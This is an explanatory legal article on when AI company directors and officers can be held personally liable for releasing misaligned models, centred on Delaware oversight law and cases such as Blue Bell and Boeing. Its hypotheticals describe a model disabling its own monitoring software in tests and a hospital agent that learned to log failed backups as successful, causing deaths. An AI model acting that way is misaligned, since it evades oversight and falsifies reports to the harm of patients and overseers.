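# Personal liability of AI company directors and executives for releasing dangerous AI systems

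## Who can be held personally liable when a company causes harm?

When a company's product injures someone, the defendant is usually the company. Personal liability means that an individual inside it, such as a board member or the chief executive, can also have to pay damages or a fine, or go to prison, for the same harm. In the United States, the rules come from several bodies of law that developed separately: company law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), regulatory statutes and criminal law. Almost all of these rules are older than the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, and courts are now starting to apply them to it.

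The harm at issue here comes from a misaligned model, an AI system that pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend and may not have noticed. Such harm can occur without anyone at the company wanting it, but someone approved the release. That person is usually a director, who sits on the board that supervises the company, or an officer, such as the chief executive, who runs it. One person can be both.

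### What limited liability covers

Limited liability protects a company's owners. A shareholder who puts $10,000 into a company that later owes its victims $1 billion can lose only the $10,000. Limited liability does not protect shareholders, directors or employees from liability for what they personally do. A chief executive who carelessly hits a pedestrian while driving between two company offices owes damages, as any other driver would. The company probably owes them too, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

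Lawyers call that last rule vicarious liability. It makes an employer responsible for what an employee does, and the employer is the company, not its chief executive. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in Meyer v. Holley (2003). A couple alleged that an estate agency's salesman had blocked their purchase of a house because of race, and they sued both the agency and its president, David Meyer. The Court held unanimously that the Fair Housing Act made the corporation liable for its salesman under ordinary vicarious liability rules, but did not make Meyer liable merely because he owned or ran the corporation. It left open whether some other theory could make him liable.

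To hold a manager personally liable, a plaintiff or prosecutor normally has to identify something the manager did or failed to do, and the duty this breached. Courts occasionally disregard a company's separate legal existence, typically where an owner has treated the company's money as their own, but this remedy targets owners and is of little use against the executives of a large listed company.

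### From negligence to knowledge

Much of the argument in such cases is about what the individual knew. For example, a chief executive might approve the release of a model that sometimes switched off its monitoring software in the developer's own tests. If she never asked for the test results, and a careful person in her post would have, she was negligent. If she read them, understood the danger and went ahead without a good reason, she was reckless. If she was practically certain that customers would come to harm, she acted with knowledge. The highest level of fault is purpose, which means she wanted to cause the harm, but hardly anyone would allege that of a software release.

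The Delaware terms "gross negligence" and "bad faith" fit awkwardly on this ladder. In company cases, Delaware judges have described gross negligence as reckless indifference or conduct outside the bounds of reason, which puts it close to recklessness, although the name suggests serious carelessness. In the law on board oversight, bad faith means knowingly disregarding one's duties. The director must have known that he was neglecting his job, but he need not have foreseen the particular injury.

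If a misaligned model behaved well in every test and nobody suspected a problem, then nobody intended the harm or knowingly risked it, and the only question is whether somebody should have suspected one. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, the corporate-law scholar Petrin (2026) expects real gaps in liability to be rare. Petrin finds them where everyone took reasonable care and an unforeseeable harm happened anyway, or where an offence requires intent or knowledge that nobody had. Otherwise a court can generally trace the harm to a corporate failure in design, training, testing, warning or supervision. That is good reason to expect the company to be liable, but much weaker reason to expect an individual to be, because a testing failure spread across a department of two hundred people may not be the fault of any one executive.

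### Four routes to an individual

The law can hold an individual rather than the company liable in four ways, and these differ in almost every respect that matters to the parties.

| Route | Who brings it | To whom the duty runs | State of mind | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by or for the company | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf | The company and its shareholders | Gross negligence for a careless decision; for disloyalty, bad faith or an unfair conflict of interest | The company |
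| Claim by a victim | The injured person or the family | People whom the individual's own conduct endangers | Often negligence; for fraud, knowledge or recklessness | The victim |
| Civil action by a regulator or attorney general | A federal agency or a state | The public, under a particular statute | Varies by statute, from none at all to knowledge | The government, and sometimes consumers through refunds |
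| Prosecution | Federal or state prosecutors | The public | Usually knowledge or intent; recklessness or criminal negligence for some deaths; none for a few regulatory crimes | The government takes fines; a court may order restitution to victims |

A single release could lead to liability by all four routes. The civil routes generally require proof that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For regulatory crimes with no mental element, an executive who had the power to prevent the violation can be guilty without having known of it. This is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which takes its modern form from the Supreme Court's 1975 Park decision. When a judgment is against an individual, the company or an insurer often pays it.

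### What directors and officers owe the company

The claim by or for the company is the least intuitive of these, since the victim plays no part in it and gets nothing from it. It rests on the idea that directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty because they manage other people's property.

Under the duty of care, Delaware directors must inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them" before making a business decision, a standard Petrin quotes from Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). In that case, the board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had approved the sale of the whole business at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held the directors grossly negligent, and the parties then settled. Delaware's legislature responded by permitting exculpation,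 a charter clause that removes liability for money damages for some breaches, chiefly carelessness. Directors of companies with such a clause now seldom have to pay anything for carelessness alone in this kind of suit.

Directors' own use of AI complicates their duty of care. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from suitably chosen experts, but Petrin points out that provisions of this kind don't cover AI tools. A board that approved a release after reading only a machine-written summary of the safety tests would therefore not have this protection. In a 2026 case, Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier, Australia's Federal Court similarly warned that AI summaries are a doubtful substitute for reading board papers carefully. Petrin thinks this may be the first judicial comment anywhere on directors' own use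 of AI. The remark was not needed to decide the case, so it is not binding, and an American court would not have to defer to it anyway.

Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own. The standard breach is self-dealing. A current example of alleged self-dealing involves Meta, an AI developer, though the case does not concern AI safety. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that union pension funds and other stockholders have sued Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. They allege that a plan for new shares would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock while cementing his control of the votes. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, states that a special committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan. Delaware law also treats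 the duty to supervise as part of the duty of loyalty. The claim for breach of that duty, called a Caremark claim, alleges that directors or officers in bad faith failed to set up a system for reporting risks or ignored what it reported.

The business judgment rule makes it harder to hold directors liable for breaching these duties. Courts presume that directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis, and will not second-guess them unless a plaintiff shows that they had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. A terrible outcome is not enough, so a board that read the safety evaluations, heard and debated the objections, and then released a model that did great damage would ordinarily win. The rule does not protect a board that never considered the matter. It is also a rule of company law, so it does not apply when an injured stranger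 sues in tort.

A claim for breach of these duties belongs to the company, and the board decides whether the company sues. Because boards rarely sue their own members, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. To decide whether a shareholder's suit is derivative or direct, Delaware courts look at who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. If a company pays billions to people harmed by its AI model, the loss is the company's, so a suit to recover that money from directors is derivative. The Meta plaintiffs, by contrast, have proposed a class action, in which stockholders sue for themselves.

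People other than shareholders have almost no way to enforce the duties that directors owe to the company. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a comparative article about companies that adopt AI, says employees have an exceptionally limited ability to enforce these duties, even when the board's decision eliminates their jobs. Someone outside the company who is harmed by its model is even less able to enforce them, and has to rely on tort law or a public authority.

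### Whose company law applies

American courts judge the duties of directors and officers by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, even if its offices are elsewhere. For the main AI developers, that state is mostly Delaware as of late 2026. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for a planned stock-market listing. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported in November that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its commitment to the public benefit. OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).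 The parent controls a public benefit corporation, which OpenAI's *Our structure* names as OpenAI Group PBC, but neither page gives the state where that subsidiary is incorporated. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Meta is also a Delaware corporation. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, early in 2026, is incorporated in Texas, according to its *Form S-1* (2026).

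Under commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice obtained, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, regards this as the most important of twenty concessions that the Delaware and California attorneys general secured. On paper, a director could not defend a hurried release by pointing to returns for investors. SpaceX, by contrast, has restricted shareholder enforcement. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that the company steers shareholder disputes to Texas's Business Court and to arbitration, and prohibits investor class actions. No court has tested the arrangement, and lawyers expect a challenge. The choice of state does little to protect an executive from anyone other than shareholders.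 An injured user sues under tort law, usually that of the place where the injury happened, and prosecutors and attorneys general enforce their own statutes.

### How harm to outsiders comes back to managers

Directors' duties to the company are less separate from harm to outsiders in practice than in doctrine. Petrin's main argument is that an outsider's claim can lead to directors being liable to the company. Someone injured by a model sues the company and perhaps its managers. If the company pays, a shareholder may try to recover its loss from the directors in a derivative suit. The shareholder still has to prove that the directors breached their own duties, and the outsider's case helps with this too, because it shows what courts expect of a company in that position and puts the board on notice.

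Petrin's examples reached very different stages. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss claims that a chatbot's makers owed a duty of care to a boy who killed himself; the parties later settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a case about an allegedly defamatory answer from ChatGPT. In Petrin's reading, such rulings depend on what the organisation did, including its warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, which gives a board a rough list of things to check. In 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms that harmed a user. The Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the two companies' boards would now do about the verdict, and said that directors who have received red flags, or warnings,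 about harm their company causes cannot simply ignore them. Petrin agrees, and adds that a board that took no steps against harms already being litigated would find its inaction hard to defend.

This works better once a similar accident has already happened. Petrin concedes that managers may struggle to foresee AI harms that have not yet occurred, and the same difficulty makes a breach harder to prove. A board can learn about the risk of chatbot-related suicides from existing lawsuits, but it has little warning that a model might conceal what it is doing from its own developer unless the company's tests or someone else's accident have already shown the behaviour. Petrin also acknowledges that no court has yet applied Delaware's oversight law to AI.

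*Corporate Accountability for AI* ends, however, by suggesting that the law should place more of the responsibility directly on the company, whether or not anyone inside it was at fault. Petrin expects that as AI systems become more autonomous and take over more of management, it will become harder to connect a given harm to a particular person's mistake. Managers would answer mainly for the systems and safeguards they put in place. In the long run, Petrin foresees their personal contributions to decisions becoming much less prominent.

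The two claims are compatible if one describes the present and the other a distant future, which is how Petrin presents them. They have different consequences for the people who approve releases. Making the company liable without proof of anyone's fault would help victims get paid, but fewer trials would reveal who knew what. For now, the premise fits a model release poorly. Even if the model is opaque, people decide to put it on the market on a particular date, with particular test results available, and the decision is usually documented. Some people would still be liable in the future Petrin describes, since a board that never built the safeguards would have failed at its one remaining job.

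## When does failing to supervise safety breach a director's duty?

Since 1996, Delaware judges have treated building such safeguards, and paying attention to what they reveal, as part of a director's job. Shareholders enforce this duty through a Caremark claim, which requires bad faith and so fails against directors who tried to meet it but did so badly. Few of these suits get far enough for a court to consider evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) described a trial in early 2026 as the first to test the limits of such claims.

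Almost all of the law therefore comes from rulings on motions to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides only whether those facts could amount to a breach. Because the claim belongs to the company, the plaintiff usually also has to show that asking the board to sue would be futile ("demand futility"), typically by alleging enough to suggest that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. A plaintiff whose claim survives can continue the case but has not yet proved anything.

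### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

In Caremark (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after federal charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery only had to decide whether to approve a settlement, but he also set out what a board owes the company. Directors must satisfy themselves in good faith that the company's reporting system is good enough to bring them the information they need in time. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgement. Only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, would show bad faith. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

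The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in Stone v. Ritter (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions as federal law requires. The court held that directors can act in bad faith in two ways. They can fail completely to set up any system for reporting or controlling risks, which is the basis of a no-system claim. Or they can have a system and consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. Lawyers call the second kind of case a red-flag claim, because plaintiffs normally try to prove conscious failure by pointing to warnings that the board received and ignored. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance programme with staff and written procedures, the board received periodic reports on it, and the court would not infer bad faith from the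 programme's failure.

Stone also settled that a failure of oversight breaches the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect directors from paying damages for it. But plaintiffs must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. They can show this in a no-system claim even if the board heard nothing about the problem, because a director who does not know that a factory is contaminated can still know that the board has never tried to find out.

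### Blue Bell: a board that heard nothing

In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products after customers fell ill with listeria, a bacterial infection. Three people died. The company shut its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to raise money on terms that diluted existing stockholders. One stockholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives.

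In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) recounted a complaint alleging that a company's directors knew almost nothing about safety problems its managers knew well. According to the complaint, regulators had been finding faults at the plants since 2009, and managers received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no discussion of listeria. In September of that year, the head of operations mentioned sanitation to the directors only to say that an outside audit had gone well. The board met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of positive samples, and still did not discuss listeria. It first did so after a recall had begun, and then left the response to management.

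The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and managers who reported regularly on operations. It thought Marchand was really complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine said that these controls belonged to management. Food regulators do not usually direct their routine requirements at the board, and a company can nominally comply with them while its directors hear nothing about safety. General reports on operations were not enough either, because managers at any company give those at nearly every board meeting. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must pass safety reports to the board.

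For a company that made little besides ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the complaint supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to monitor it. A mission-critical risk is a legal or safety risk so central to the business that the board itself must have a way to monitor it. The court considered only whether the board had tried to set up a monitoring system, and expressly declined to examine how effective one would have been. A standing committee and a quarterly safety report might well have defeated the claim. Most of the earlier suits that Strine reviewed had failed because the plaintiffs had to admit that the board had some monitoring system.

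### Clovis: warnings in the board's own papers

A few months later, Vice Chancellor Slights (2019) of the Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to directors who had received plenty of information. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* concerned a cancer-drug company with nothing on the market and one especially promising drug, Roci, in clinical trials. Under the trial's rules, a patient counted as responding only if a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Clovis was telling investors that about 60% of patients responded.

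The complaint alleged that this figure included unconfirmed responses and that the directors could see this from their own papers. In June 2014 managers told them the rate would improve as patients got their second and third scans. A later slide labelled the figure "Unconfirmed", and another compared it with the confirmed rate of a rival drug. The directors then signed an annual report and a share prospectus that repeated the inflated number. When Clovis announced in November 2015 that the confirmed rate was as low as 28% to 34%, its shares fell by 70%.

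Slights let the red-flag claim proceed. He wrote that a board must oversee a mission-critical operation more rigorously when outside regulation governs it, as drug regulation governed this trial. The defendants argued that the rules had not clearly required confirmed responses at that point, but he could not resolve that factual dispute on a motion to dismiss. The directors' expertise can't have helped their defense, since one was a Harvard medical professor who had led many first-in-human drug trials, and it is hard to believe that nobody on the board understood the slides.

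The judge dismissed a separate claim that some directors and the finance chief had sold shares on inside information, because the sales were tiny compared with the shares they kept. So directors can act in bad faith, as oversight claims define it, without profiting from it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) allowed claims over the 737 MAX to go ahead even though Boeing had four business segments, five standing board committees and a formal annual review of its main risks. Blue Bell and Clovis had each depended on one product. Two 737 MAXs had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pushed the nose down.

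The plaintiffs alleged that none of this oversight covered the safety of the aircraft. No committee was responsible for it. The audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the start of its development and its grounding. According to Zurn's 2021 opinion, the directors heard about a workplace safety programme called Go4Zero, but engineers' concerns about the aircraft went to an internal review body with no link to the board. The directors approved the 737 MAX at a meeting in August 2011. Three people who attended said that no director asked whether putting larger engines on an existing design would affect safety. In December 2018, weeks after the first crash, an update to the audit committee did not list product safety among the company's compliance risks.

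According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), Zurn found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged both kinds of claim. They alleged that the board set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and second crashes. After this ruling, directors of a large and varied company could not assume that mission-critical risks were a problem only for single-product firms. They also could not rely on a sophisticated general risk process if it left out the most important risk.

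But Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the plaintiffs had not shown that the board could not decide for itself whether to sue them.

The parties settled in November 2021, before trial, and the court approved the terms early the next year. Boeing received $237.5 million. It also agreed to keep at least three directors with relevant technical or safety expertise and to give the board regular safety reports. The board had made some reforms before the settlement. It set up its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019 and split the jobs of chief executive and board chair that October. Together these changes became the directors' main defence in 2026.

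### McDonald's and the duty of officers

The earlier cases mainly concerned directors. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers also owe the company a duty of oversight. In that case, McDonald's shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed colleagues himself. An officer's duty normally covers the part of the company they run, so a head of human resources must watch for workplace misconduct, while a chief executive must oversee the whole business. An officer who finds a serious problem must deal with it or report it to someone more senior.

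The ruling did not lead to a judgment against Fairhurst. In March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, and the rest of the suit ended too. Bloomberg Law attributes the dismissal to the board's efforts to improve a toxic workplace culture. Laster reasoned that when directors learn of a red flag, the business judgment rule protects how they choose to respond unless they act disloyally or in bad faith.

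Under McDonald's and Boeing, officers have a duty of oversight, but a shareholder can seldom enforce it without also having a strong case against most of the board. A chief executive who hid a danger from the directors may have behaved worse than they did, but because the directors are innocent, they still decide whether the company sues. Marchand was an exception, in which the Supreme Court revived the claims against Blue Bell's executives because too many directors had close ties to the family that ran the company.

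### Boeing's second case

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, then audited Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems and identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements.

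Three public pension funds sued twenty-five current and former Boeing directors and officers. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability, on the theory that a company that promised reform and failed again deserves stricter treatment. The same judge heard the case and dismissed every claim on 13 August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

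| | Claims over the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Claims over the 2024 door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, with at least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Aircraft safety at full board meetings | Not a regular item | On the agenda of every meeting |
| Staff concerns about safety | No route to the board | Regular reports on a confidential "Speak Up" programme |
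| Serious incidents | No required reporting to the board | Reports to the board or committee within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Claims against directors | Survived, then settled | Dismissed |
| Claims against officers | Dismissed | Dismissed |

The table lists allegations alongside records. In 2021 the plaintiffs could point to a near-total absence of board papers on aircraft safety. In the second case they had ninety-five pages of allegations summarising what the directors had read over three years. They could no longer claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety, and they argued that nearly every update on manufacturing trouble was a red flag. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She thought the plaintiffs' argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

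In Zurn's account, a red flag has to warn the board that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, clearly enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Much of what the directors read was about ordinary business difficulties, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and defective parts from Spirit. Other reports concerned safety or legal compliance but had no connection with the accident. They dealt with debris left inside aircraft, poor control of tools, unapproved parts, and alleged retaliation against employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Zurn required the misconduct behind a warning to resemble the misconduct that caused the harm, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that any of these problems contributed to the blowout.

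The allegations about "stamping" were stronger. Workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a required step, and reports to the board's audit committee in 2022 and 2023 listed incorrect stamping as part of a high-priority risk. According to the 2023 report, the problem had held steady since 2021 and the company's efforts had not yet produced a meaningful improvement. In Zurn's view, managers were investigating the causes, retraining staff and trying again, and had not told the board that it needed to step in. That reading is defensible under a test of bad faith, since failing to fix a problem is different from deliberately neglecting it. But it is generous to the directors, because a report that a breach has persisted for three years despite attempts to fix it is also a warning that those attempts aren't working.

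The missing removal records were the problem most closely connected to the accident, because nobody had recorded the removal of the four bolts. Board papers mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But the plaintiffs had not alleged that the directors knew what the letters and notices were about, so Zurn held that the papers had given them no warning about removal records. This reasoning is the most troubling part of the ruling, because it means a vague report exposes a director to less risk than a precise one. A board that kept its papers vague on purpose would be acting in bad faith, but a shareholder would have to allege specific facts showing that purpose, and directors are unlikely to have put it in writing.

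### Why the production targets did not show bad faith

The pension funds also alleged that the board had approved production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They relied on In re Massey Energy (2011), in which the complaint alleged that a coal company's chief executive had knowingly violated mine-safety laws to cut costs. The judge found it plausible that the company's leaders had broken the law as a business strategy. Directors who do that are disloyal even if they expect the company to profit.

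Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing. The plaintiffs did not allege that the monthly aircraft production targets were illegal, and setting such targets is a business decision. She would not infer that the directors knew the schedule was unsafe merely because they knew manufacturing had risks and one of those risks later materialised.

The complaint also described repeated production delays. In April 2022 managers forecast a rate of 38 aircraft a month by the end of that year. By December they had moved the date to mid-2023, in a presentation that marked staffing, quality, supply chain and factory health as yellow or red risks. Another presentation to the board, in April 2023, described the plan as "proceeding with manageable risk". Zurn took the delays as evidence that the board was exercising judgement in good faith. The delays do not prove that the revised schedule was safe, but Zurn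 did not have to decide that question.

### Did the second ruling change the law?

Lawyers disagree about how much the Boeing ruling changed the law. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as narrowing liability. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose law firm defended Boeing and its directors, treat it as restating existing limits in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. The result is certainly consistent with precedent, since AmSouth's directors won in 2006 on much the same ground. If the ruling did narrow liability, it did so by requiring a board paper to identify a violation more precisely before it counts as a warning.

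Zurn's reasoning in 2026 depended on what the directors had done and been told, so the number of injuries does not explain the difference between the two outcomes. With the same records, the directors would have had the same defence if the aircraft had crashed, although a crash that killed hundreds would change how any later warning was judged.

Boeing's directors still face litigation over the door plug. Shareholders had also sued in a federal court in Virginia over what the company told investors about its safety oversight, and those claims survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024. Zurn treated them as separate, because a misleading statement about oversight does not establish that the oversight itself was in bad faith. A board can therefore meet its duty of oversight and still be accused of exaggerating how well it did so.

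### What happened when claims reached trial

Meta's shareholders got to trial first. They claimed that Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had ignored red flags about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The trial began in July 2025 and ended in a settlement on its second day, as Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* reported. The settlement was for $190 million, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

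The Blue Bell case took much longer. After the Supreme Court revived it in 2019, the board appointed a committee to investigate. The committee decided the company should pursue the claims itself, which put Blue Bell on the plaintiff's side against its current and former leaders. In 2024 it handed the case back to the estate of Marchand, who had died two years earlier. Blue Bell then argued that a $60 million settlement of a different lawsuit in 2020 had released the claims. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected the argument in December 2025. Montgomery (2025), in *Del. Court Keeps Alive Board Liability Claims In Blue Bell Suit*, reported that Cook cited questions about why nobody had raised the releases for five years.

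The trial was due to open on 24 February 2026, and it ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, but also reported that days of their testimony had caused surprise in court at the company's system for reporting red flags, "or lack thereof". The court does not appear to have published a decision as of early December 2026. When Zurn surveyed the oversight cases in August, she cited only the 2019 appeal.

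At trial, directors can give testimony that a court would not consider on a motion to dismiss. In 2019 the justices could infer that Blue Bell's board had made no effort to monitor food safety because the minutes recorded no discussion of it. At trial a director can testify that the board discussed food safety without writing anything down, or that she honestly believed the existing arrangements were adequate. The judge must decide whether to believe her. Even an unconvincing account may be enough, because Marchand's estate has to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and incompetence would not establish that.

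A judgment for the estate would show for the first time what evidence proves bad faith in a case of this kind. A judgment for the directors could be nearly as important. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Law, suggested before the trial that the court might explain how companies must comply but set the standard for liability so high that it "has no real bite".

### How often do these claims succeed?

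Courts have continued to allow some new oversight claims to proceed. In September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims involving Teligent, a drug maker. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) presents the decision as a reminder to officers as well as boards. In January 2026 the court allowed a suit over eXp World Holdings, an estate agency group, in which shareholders allege that the founder helped to conceal rapes and sexual assaults allegedly committed by the group's top agents. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) notes that sexual misconduct is a rare basis for an oversight claim.

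An earlier suit accused directors of Cencora, a drug distributor, of ignoring suspiciously large shipments of opioids. It survived dismissal and settled for $111 million.

These cases, like those against leaders of Blue Bell, Clovis, Boeing, Meta and McDonald's, are some of the oversight claims that have at least partly survived dismissal since 2019. The Boeing, Cencora and Meta settlements total $538.5 million. The McDonald's case ended in dismissal, and only Blue Bell's has gone through a full trial. We can't calculate a success rate from these examples, because it would also have to include the suits that judges dismissed and those that lawyers investigated but never filed. The settlements reflect what the parties would pay or accept to avoid a trial whose outcome nobody could predict from past cases, so they don't measure guilt.

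### Does the rule reward paperwork?

Critics can argue that the law rewards boards for holding meetings and keeping minutes, regardless of actual safety. They can point to Marchand, where the Supreme Court declined to examine how well a monitoring system works, and to the second Boeing case, where the claim failed because records showed meetings and corrective plans.

Much of the lawyers' advice after that ruling was to keep good records. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a firm known for advising boards, said that a good-faith effort at oversight, if "appropriately documented", helps protect directors from liability. Nelles and colleagues recommended written records of investigation and follow-up. Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, added that good documentation might prevent a suit, because lawyers who obtain a company's internal records may decide not to file. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026),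 in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, addressed the monitoring itself, telling directors to check that it provides meaningful oversight.

Defenders of the rule reply that a board that sets up a reporting system to avoid a no-system claim will start to receive warnings, and each specific warning can support a red-flag claim if the directors ignore it. Clovis's board papers were the plaintiffs' best evidence. Once directors have been warned, the easiest way for them to avoid liability is to deal with the problem. Zurn made a version of this point when she endorsed an earlier description of the doctrine as a "prod" towards greater care.

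The reply works well for Blue Bell. The missing information was simple, managers already had it, and a rule requiring them to send positive listeria tests to the board might have prompted a recall before anyone died. The reply is weaker when a company already knows about a problem and keeps failing to fix it. After the second Boeing ruling, a cautious general counsel could meet the standard with regular reports that describe problems in broad terms and attach a corrective plan to each one. The directors would then have a system and could show that someone was responding, but they would face little legal pressure to find out whether the response was working.

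Boeing offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Before the crashes, its directors had no regular discussion of aircraft safety. By 2024 they had one at every meeting, and the safety committee met within a day of the blowout. More information was clearly reaching the board, but the shareholders' suit doesn't explain all of the change, since the board had created the committee two years before the settlement and Boeing had also made commitments to the Justice Department and the FAA. The added information also didn't prevent the bolts from being left out. No board could have checked the bolts, but it could have asked why stamping errors were no rarer in 2023 than in 2021, and set a date by which production would slow if they hadn't become rarer. Failing to ask might make someone a poor director, but under Delaware law she would not be acting in bad faith unless she knew that she was neglecting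 her duty.

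## Would releasing a misaligned model breach that duty?

No Delaware court appears to have answered this question as of early December 2026. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that none had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk, and *Operational AI Washing*, written by Akerman lawyers for Law360, says there is still no final decision. In the nearest case, which concerned data rather than a model's behaviour, a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had let its parent centralise customer data to train AI. The judge dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue first would have been futile (Law360, *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile*, 2024).

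Any answer is therefore a prediction from older cases, and a hypothetical example makes it more concrete. Suppose Larkfield, a Delaware company, sells a single product, an AI agent that maintains hospitals' computer systems overnight. During training, the agent scored higher whenever its log showed a completed backup. Nobody at Larkfield wanted false logs, but the agent learned to record failed backups as successful. Some months after release, forty hospitals suffer outages, try to restore their patient records and find that the backups don't exist. Patients die, and Larkfield pays $800 million to settle with families and hospitals. A shareholder brings a derivative suit to recover that money from the directors. Larkfield's charter has the usual exculpation clause, so the shareholder has to show bad faith.

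### Business risk and law-breaking

The directors would first argue that they misjudged a business risk. Delaware judges distinguish this from failing to stop the company from breaking the law. Directors who only failed to see how badly a lawful activity might turn out almost always win.

Chancellor William Chandler applied this distinction after the subprime mortgage crisis, in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). The bank had about $55 billion of exposure to risky home loans and lost heavily when borrowers defaulted. Its shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored red flags, including the bankruptcies of several mortgage lenders and a 2005 newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble. Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. The board's audit and risk committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, and signs of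 trouble in the wider market did not show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. He also doubted that a court looking back could tell bad judgement from bad luck, since a board can correctly estimate a small chance of an enormous loss and still suffer it.

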